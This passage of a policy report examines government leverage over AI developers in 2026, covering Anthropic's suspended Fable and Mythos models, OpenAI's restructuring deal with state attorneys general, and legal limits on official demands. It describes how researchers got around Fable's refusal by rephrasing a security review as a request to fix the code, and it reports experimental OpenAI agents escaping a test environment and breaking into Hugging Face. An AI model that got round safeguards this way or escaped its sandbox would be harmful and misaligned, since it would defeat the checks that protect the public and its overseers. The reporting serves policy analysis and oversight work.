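Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the June 26 list had more than 100 names. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in that day's letter of "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Reuters, which saw the June 30 letter, reported that Anthropic's promises extend to "future models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

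After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic did not go back to choosing Mythos customers on its own. As of June 30, it had restored access for a group of American organizations and was still working with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could have access.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who has held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. By her account, Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs. The researchers then turned its output into scripts by hand that could test the repairs. Since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

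Moussouris argued that this request is also the one defenders most need such a model to answer. She wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make Fable worse at defense. Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals from companies such as Google, Nvidia and Adobe signed it. The signers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could do similar code reviews.

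Anthropic's later tests on weaker models supported this. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), did not mention this. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

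Officials described a much more serious bypass. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. If that were true, an attacker could have used Fable to search a whole operating system for flaws and build complete attacks from them, the ability that set Mythos apart. Stamos said Amazon did not claim to have done this.

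The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how severe the flaw was, though Anthropic produced or commissioned much of it. The government has published nothing that would let outsiders check its version. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's testers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would mean that by the end of June CAISI did not share the alarm that led to the order.

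Officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had learned of the bypass the day before, and Fable was open to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that the bypass would not work in other cases. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning how dangerous the underlying model was, and Stamos thinks it partly brought the situation on itself. A short pause while experts examined the report would have been easy to defend. That pause could have ended once tests showed what the bypass did, but the controls on Fable lasted 18 days.

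### What the order achieved for safety

The new classifier's 99 percent success rate covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well Fable would resist a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A blocked attacker may therefore get similar help from Opus 4.8, unless it refuses.

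Moussouris complained in July that "trigger-happy guardrails" were stopping defenders and wasting computing power. She had opposed the repair from the start, and her complaint does not measure the problem, but Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier blocks more harmless requests. For this flaw, then, the order improved safety very little, and some of the burden fell on defenders.

Anthropic's wider promises may prove more useful. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that testers can attack both before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, to share its reports on hackers before publishing them, and to provide staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research. It has set up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock and a program through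 which outside researchers can submit them.

These promises are more specific than Lutnick's summary of them, and a government tester could tell whether Anthropic had kept most of them. But Anthropic described them as a mixture of new proposals and work it was already doing, so the order can't have prompted all of them. Outsiders will also find them hard to check. Days after the June 2 executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, so the public may again learn the results only from the company being tested.

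Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging bypasses. The draft scale rates a technique on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two and higher on the others, because a three-word request worked and the press soon printed the words. A developer that wrote its own scale would naturally give weight to the point in its favour, but with such a scale the two sides could have argued on June 12 about how the technique scored, rather than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

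The government's demand had less to do with export controls than it first appears. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and officials did fear Chinese access, but an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily, and the classifier does not specifically stop distillation. The department removed the controls after Anthropic fixed the bypass, and Fable went back on sale around the world. Either the worry about China was never the main reason, or Anthropic's other promises satisfied it. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not publish the evaluation.

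The order raised suspicion about officials' motives because it came while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and an official complained to Axios that Anthropic had consulted an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether security or hostility was driving the decision. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. There is no evidence that officials received money or a private benefit.

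Stamos suggested that officials might have panicked over something they did not fully understand, or might have wanted an excuse to punish a company that had not "bent the knee". The administration slowed OpenAI two weeks later despite being on good terms with it, which supports the first explanation somewhat better.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

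OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and it waited 12 days. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued. A background threat can influence a company in this way even if officials never threaten it directly, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway because it had been testing models with the government for years. It is unknown whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer. Public accounts describe a waiting period and a list of partners, but they do not mention any flaw that testers found or OpenAI fixed. OpenAI called the reviews unsustainable.

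The order also affected customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Stamos relayed a warning from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, that companies, especially outside the United States, would now download the weights of a backup model because officials in Washington could switch off an American one overnight. Fable had been on sale for only a few days, so few businesses depended on it, but shutting off an older model would have caused outages around the world.

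Models with public weights are also a problem for any review system that relies on export controls. On June 16, while Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which anyone can download. Stamos placed it only a few percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on many programming tasks. The Commerce Department can't recall such a model by sending a letter. The export rules also exempt software that its maker has distributed widely, so an American developer that published its weights might have a better legal defense than Anthropic, which kept its weights private and put filters in front of them.

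The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, but it was still unpublished on October 13. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If the framework limits sharing with foreign governments, developers could lose one of the few outside testers that officials in Washington do not control.

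Keeping the test itself secret is defensible because a published list of the hacking skills that trigger a review would tell attackers what to look for, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not justify keeping the rest of the framework secret, such as how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can object. Large developers that negotiated with officials probably know these details, but a smaller company that did not take part may not know whether its next model needs a review.

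### Licensing in practice

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that Congress would have to set standards if the government was going to switch models on and off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model". Conner made the fullest case in August for the Center for American Progress, writing that no single step created a licensing system, but officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it.

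The administration responds that the system is voluntary, as the June 2 order provides, and that it acted against Anthropic as a last resort. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the administration's top priority but "our hands were tied". Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

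Kessler then weakened the claim that the system is voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could use them on anyone who stayed outside the order's process. Companies can still legally refuse a review, but few with billions of dollars at stake would risk an export ban to do so.

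The review system may fall short of licensing. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal a refusal. Developers in 2026 could count on neither, although they could still release a model without asking, at their own risk. Anthropic does not oppose the government having the power to block models. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model when outside testers find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. The bills in Congress, covered in a later section, differ mainly in how they would provide that protection.

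Conner gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a powerful model before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody. He does not claim that this has happened. But the framework and the list of trusted partners are both secret, so if a developer received an improper demand along with a safety condition, it might be the only one outside the government to know.

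## State attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta published the terms they obtained from OpenAI in October 2025, whereas federal officials have not published the terms of their review system for frontier models. Jennings and Bonta had no power at the time to regulate AI safety. They obtained safety terms because OpenAI's parent is a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities.

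### The power over a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm to pay for this work. The nonprofit controlled the business, and a cap limited what investors could earn. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted a structure that would let it raise far more money.

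The people a charity is meant to help can rarely sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so the state acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware Attorney General Jennings represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California law makes Attorney General Bonta responsible for protecting charitable assets in his state, even if the charity is from another state. Either could have asked a court to block a plan that underpaid the charity for the business or abandoned its mission.

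A lawsuit would have hurt OpenAI even if the company had won, because investors would have hesitated to buy shares in a company whose structure a judge might undo. Sam Altman put OpenAI's financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. As with the FCC's merger conditions, the company made the commitments and the officials agreed not to object.

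### How the plan changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working in areas such as health care and education. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had started her review in October 2024, and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

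The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had criticized the restructuring.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | It appoints the company's directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
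| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, and a right to more shares |

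According to Delaware's account, OpenAI changed course in May because of "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk, an early backer, who was suing to stop the conversion. In March a federal judge had refused to block it but offered him an early trial. Still, most of the improvements in the last column are conditions that the attorneys general set, and only they could promise that the two states would not object.

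The nonprofit also gave up its right to profits above the cap, and OpenAI has not published enough about the cap for outsiders to judge whether the new stake was fair compensation. The nonprofit will get its extra shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would better serve the public.

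### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection with most of the same commitments. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this duty into the company's certificate of incorporation.

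The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. A September 2024 board resolution had already given the committee authority over safety. The attorneys general ensured that this authority would stay with the nonprofit and that the company would sign a contract giving it a right of approval. OpenAI must also tell Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority.

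Several other terms help officials watch the company:

- At least one more director, besides Kolter, must serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own rights.

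OpenAI also agreed that the company would follow its charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first and help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company the way the certificate does.

The term on children is vague: OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. In September 2025, while both attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, they warned the company of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for young users (Associated Press, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. The reviews may have sped up the release, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit alleging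 that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

In the first commitment in the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, which has little to do with safety. The preamble refers to thousands of jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. Bonta mentioned the commitment alongside safety when he announced the deal. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It*, a news digest, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that OpenAI's executives were considering leaving California.

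The preamble is about the state's economy. Bonta could fairly argue, though, that a charity that had moved away would be harder to supervise, because his authority depends on its having business or assets in California. There is no public evidence that he gave up a safety term to get this one.

### Whether the nonprofit is really in control

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal was announced, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board and the company's board had the same members apart from Kolter. Directors who think mainly about the company's success are unlikely to use the nonprofit's power to remove themselves. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any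 12 months.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, replied in effect that the matter was legally settled because the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Kolter later offered stronger evidence when he testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The committee had delayed other models by requesting more information, he said, and nobody had pushed back.

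Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman's complaint, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, and the delays may have come before the restructuring. At the same trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If other directors share his view, the committee's authority may depend heavily on Kolter.

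### The first year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI against 20 commitments. It found clear compliance with five, including those on the headquarters and the committee's power to halt releases. It could only presume compliance with eight, mostly because OpenAI had published so little. It considered OpenAI potentially in breach of three: the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for independent directors.

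The coalition is a critic, and its findings carry the important qualifier "potentially", but its evidence on resources is fairly strong. The nonprofit had no chief executive and no known staff for overseeing the company, which left the work to a committee of part-time directors. On independence, the coalition counted six of ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether such ties matter.

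OpenAI met one outstanding commitment on September 9, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, called this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. The appointment did at least give Kolter a colleague who knows AI safety and has no duty to shareholders.

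OpenAI's safety rules have become harder to determine. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 the company published a narrower framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which took effect that January. A developer that breaks the framework it files under that law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain complains that some of OpenAI's strongest promises, such as halting development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger, appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

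### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents (AI systems acting on their own) took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

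Deciding whether to stop the tests is surely a safety decision, so the directors' duty to consider only the mission applied. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's power to halt releases could not have helped, because the models that did the damage were unreleased. Its authority also covers development, so it could have demanded stricter testing, but only if it knew about the problem. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

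Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served one. On November 16 Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company, alleging in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has stonewalled his subpoenas.

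Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gotten into other organizations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

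Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could use against any company. The memorandum contains no penalties, and to prove a breach of the mission-only duty he would have to show what the directors were thinking. The memorandum also provided for regular meetings with him and "timely information", but Bonta said that a year later he could not get the facts even with subpoenas.

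Attorneys general with no special authority over OpenAI have also investigated it. In June, 42 of them were examining how it handles users' safety and data and how it protects children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). One said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates models. Neither attorney general is known to have taken action over the dismissals. The memorandum does not protect employees who raise concerns, and such protection matters more when officials depend on the company for information.

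### The planned stock listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, and its finance chief has told employees that it will be public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. The nonprofit must also approve any new class of shares that can vote for directors, except in some acquisitions. But the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. A listing requires notice to Bonta only if it changes control or weakens those shares.

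Selling new shares also shrinks the nonprofit's ordinary stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that it may have fallen from 26 percent to about 22 percent after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have taken about 90 percent of the other shares before that sale and about 86 percent after it, so the protection is weaker but still strong.

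An upcoming listing gives officials more leverage, because a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to settle its disputes first. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing. That pressure will probably ease once the shares are trading.

### How much hold an approval gives

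The safety terms suit the attorneys general's power unusually well, because charity law exists to keep a charity to its mission, and OpenAI's mission is to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. The two attorneys general happen to have this power because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. They could not have used it to ask Google or Meta for a safety committee, because no charity controls those companies.

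The promises about board seats, notice and reports are specific enough for an outsider to check. The central promise is harder to check because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" issues, and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public. Bonta is entitled to a copy, so he can check it, but the public can't see the results. California also kept a large employer, and there is no evidence that either attorney general gained personally.

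It is less clear whether the changes will outlast the threat. The two officials gave up most of their bargaining power when they agreed not to object. A court would be very reluctant to unwind a company that investors valued at $852 billion five months after that agreement. Bonta can go to court over a breach, but unlike the Commerce Department after it lifted its ban on ZTE, he has no deposit to seize and no easy way to withdraw his approval.

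Parts of the agreement are lasting. It has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. More importantly, Jennings and Bonta kept the nonprofit in charge of safety, and so kept their own authority over how its directors use that power. Under the first plan they would have lost nearly all of that authority. Their successors will inherit it, and it does not depend on who is president.

Public Citizen has criticized OpenAI for seeking federal policy that would end the two states' power to regulate it. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI might not affect state charity law, depending on its wording. But supervising a charity's directors is an indirect way to control a dangerous model. Neither attorney general has yet tried to prove in court that OpenAI's directors put money ahead of safety.

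## Legal limits and designs that tie leverage to safety

When California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he also obtained a promise that the company would keep its headquarters in the state. No judge has considered whether an attorney general may ask for that in return for not suing. American courts have a clear test for such demands only when they are conditions of a building permit. Companies that need other permissions must rely on narrower protections, mainly for speech and exports.

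### What officials may demand for a building permit

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has used this rule to limit exactions, the things officials demand in return for a permit.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their strip of beach. It argued that the larger house would hide the sea from people on the road. The Court accepted that this might justify refusing the permit, but said that letting people walk on the beach would not restore the view from the road. It ruled that a condition must serve the same purpose as a refusal would, and called a demand without that link "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

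*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much officials can demand. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double her plumbing supply store in Oregon, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. Both demands were related to the project, since a larger paved site sheds more water and a larger store draws more traffic. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the traffic. The Court required "rough proportionality", meaning officials must show that the demand roughly matches the harm from the particular project.

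Two later cases stopped officials from avoiding these tests. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency refused a permit after the landowner declined to pay for work on public land miles away. The Court applied both tests even though he had paid nothing and the agency had asked for money rather than land. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a county charged a man a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a manufactured home on his land, using a schedule its elected board had adopted. The justices unanimously held that a legislature's demands face the same tests as an official's. They left open how closely a standard fee must match the effects of each project.

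Suppose a company applies to a county to build a 100-megawatt data center to train frontier models. The area needs a new $80 million substation that can carry 400 megawatts. The county might ask for any of the following.

| Demand | Link to a harm the building causes | Proportion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million toward the substation | Yes | Yes; the company will use a quarter of the capacity | Lawful |
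| The full $80 million | Yes | No; others will use the rest | Unlawful |
| Guards and locked server rooms | Probably; the building would attract thieves | Yes, if the cost is modest | Probably lawful |
| Outside tests of every model trained there | Doubtful; the danger comes from the model, wherever the company trains it | Hard to measure | Probably unlawful |
| $5 million for a sports arena | No | Does not matter | Unlawful |

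The test would bar the arena payment, which is a plain quid pro quo. It would probably also bar the model tests, the only demand that directly concerns AI safety, because a county has power over land rather than software.

A federal permit to release a model would face a looser standard, because courts have mostly confined these tests to land. The nearest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about a law that required pesticide makers to submit safety data to register their products for sale. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but it let the government set conditions on registration if the company knew them in advance and they were rationally related to a legitimate aim. The government could not freely break earlier promises to keep data confidential.

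In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government tried to use the Monsanto case to defend taking part of farmers' raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. Chief Justice Roberts answered, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The remark suggests that the government can demand more information from the seller of a hazardous product. An AI developer would therefore probably lose a challenge to a published requirement that it let testers examine a model with advanced hacking abilities. It would have a better case against a demand for a share of its revenue, though no court has ruled on such a demand.

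### Threats against speech

The First Amendment limits how officials may pressure a company to suppress speech. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to warn the public about indecent books. It had no power to ban anything, but it sent one distributor at least 35 notices listing objectionable titles and reminding him that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited to ask what he had done about the notices, and he stopped selling the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court called this censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

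The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case go forward. Lower courts had considered an official's wording and tone, whether the official had power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to bad consequences. The Court found these factors useful but did not make them a checklist. Vullo could criticize the NRA and punish real insurance violations, but she could not use her regulatory power to silence the group's advocacy.

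In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim against Vullo because the law in 2018 had not been clear enough for her to know she was breaking it.

Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, came closer to an open threat in September 2025. He objected to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." The FCC licenses ABC's stations, and ABC suspended the show within hours. It brought Kimmel back in less than a week, after a public outcry, and did not sue.

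Skydance's promises about news coverage at CBS are harder to challenge because the company volunteered them while it waited for merger approval. In the Bantam case, the publishers sued rather than the distributor who had given in, so a CBS journalist might try the same. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court ruled that social media users lacked standing because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A journalist would have the same trouble showing that the FCC, rather than the new owners, had changed the coverage.

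For AI companies, this protection is strongest when officials punish public criticism, the issue on which the two Anthropic rulings disagreed. It is less certain when officials press a developer to change what its model produces. In a 2025 case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The protection also doesn't cover demands for money or investment, which make up much of what officials have asked for in return for AI chips.

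### Charges on exports

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." but the government can still charge exporters for a service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a harbor upkeep charge of 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. It held that a charge for a service must fairly match the exporter's use of that service. A ship does not use more of a harbor because its cargo is worth more, so the charge was a tax and the government could not collect it on exports.

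Nvidia's payments would have trouble passing this test, because they also rise with the price. Nobody has suggested that checking the chips costs close to a quarter of their price. Calling them a fee for handling a licence doesn't help, because the 2018 export statute forbids such fees.

The government has two better answers. First, factories in Taiwan make the H20, and a chip shipped from there to China is never exported from an American state, so the clause may not apply to it. Second, although the H200 passes through the United States, the government collects its share as an import tariff. Because of the tariff's exemptions, much of it falls on chips that are about to be re-exported, so a judge would have to decide whether it is really a charge on imports.

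### Why companies seldom benefit from these limits

The statute that bans licence fees also exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask a judge to strike down an unreasonable decision. A company must instead argue that officials broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, which is much harder.

Judges also defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court gave substantial respect to the government's judgment about China when it upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose the American market. Congress had debated and passed that law, so the case is weaker support for deferring to a letter from one cabinet secretary.

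Secrecy makes a legal challenge even harder, though not always impossible. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that it could not review the president's decision, but that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. An AI developer could use that ruling to ask for reasons, but it could not show that its model fell below the threshold in Executive Order 14409, because the test is classified.

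When officials make a request and the company agrees, there may be no decision to challenge. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court reviews an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 had no formal legal consequences. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the June 2 order is similar. The order cites no statute that would support mandatory review, and courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory system without one, but the administration avoided that test by calling the system voluntary.

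Even a company with a good case may not want to wait for a court to rule, because an AI model can lose most of its commercial advantage in months and litigation can take far longer. Coy Koontz applied for his Florida permit in 1994, and the Supreme Court ruled for his family more than a decade after he died.

### Designs that would narrow the bargain

Because lawsuits are slow and uncertain, many proposals would change what officials must do before and during a review. The fullest set is in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) by Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant. She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but asks for rules on how officials do it.

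Officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Export rules have similarly set public limits on encryption strength and chip performance for decades. De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict before it finishes training whether its model will need a review. Published triggers would make it harder for officials to review a critic's model and skip a friend's. But companies design around public limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. De Mooy notes that the usual measure for AI, the amount of computation used in training, misses improvements made cheaply afterwards. She would use computation only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities.

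Requiring written reasons would also limit favours, because officials would have to connect each condition to a published standard. De Mooy would allow only a fixed set of outcomes, from full release to restriction under a named law, with an appeal to a different government body. The June letter to Anthropic would have failed the written-reasons requirement because it did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Officials could still give a false reason, but that would be easier to challenge than a decision with no stated reason.

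Time limits reduce the harm from delay only if they bind officials, and the FCC's target for merger reviews does not. De Mooy proposes letting a model go on sale when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Antitrust review already works like this, since companies may complete a deal if the agencies do nothing within the waiting period. But officials have found ways around deadlines. Federal law gives states a year to rule on water permits for hydroelectric dams, and some states had companies withdraw and resubmit the same application every year. An appeals court rejected the practice in 2019 in a case about dams on the Klamath River. An overworked agency might also let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline, so it would need enough testers.

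Disclosure would expose quid pro quos. The Tunney Act already requires some disclosure for antitrust settlements. A rule for AI could make officials publish every commitment a company offers while awaiting a decision, including investments and donations, though officials could still hint at what they want. De Mooy also proposes publishing the criteria for joining the group of about 100 organizations with early access to restricted models, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and how long the reviews took. If officials stopped reporting, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and after repeated failures the program would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

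The most important design may be to separate the people who test a model from those who want to buy or profit from it. The National Security Agency sets the threshold for covered models and has used Mythos. An agency in that position could exaggerate a model's danger to keep others from using it, or play the danger down because it needs the model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department broke up an office that had both collected oil royalties and enforced safety rules.

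CAISI seems to be moving the other way. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This link might speed up decisions in an emergency, but it would also make it easier for political staff to influence a test result before anyone else sees it.

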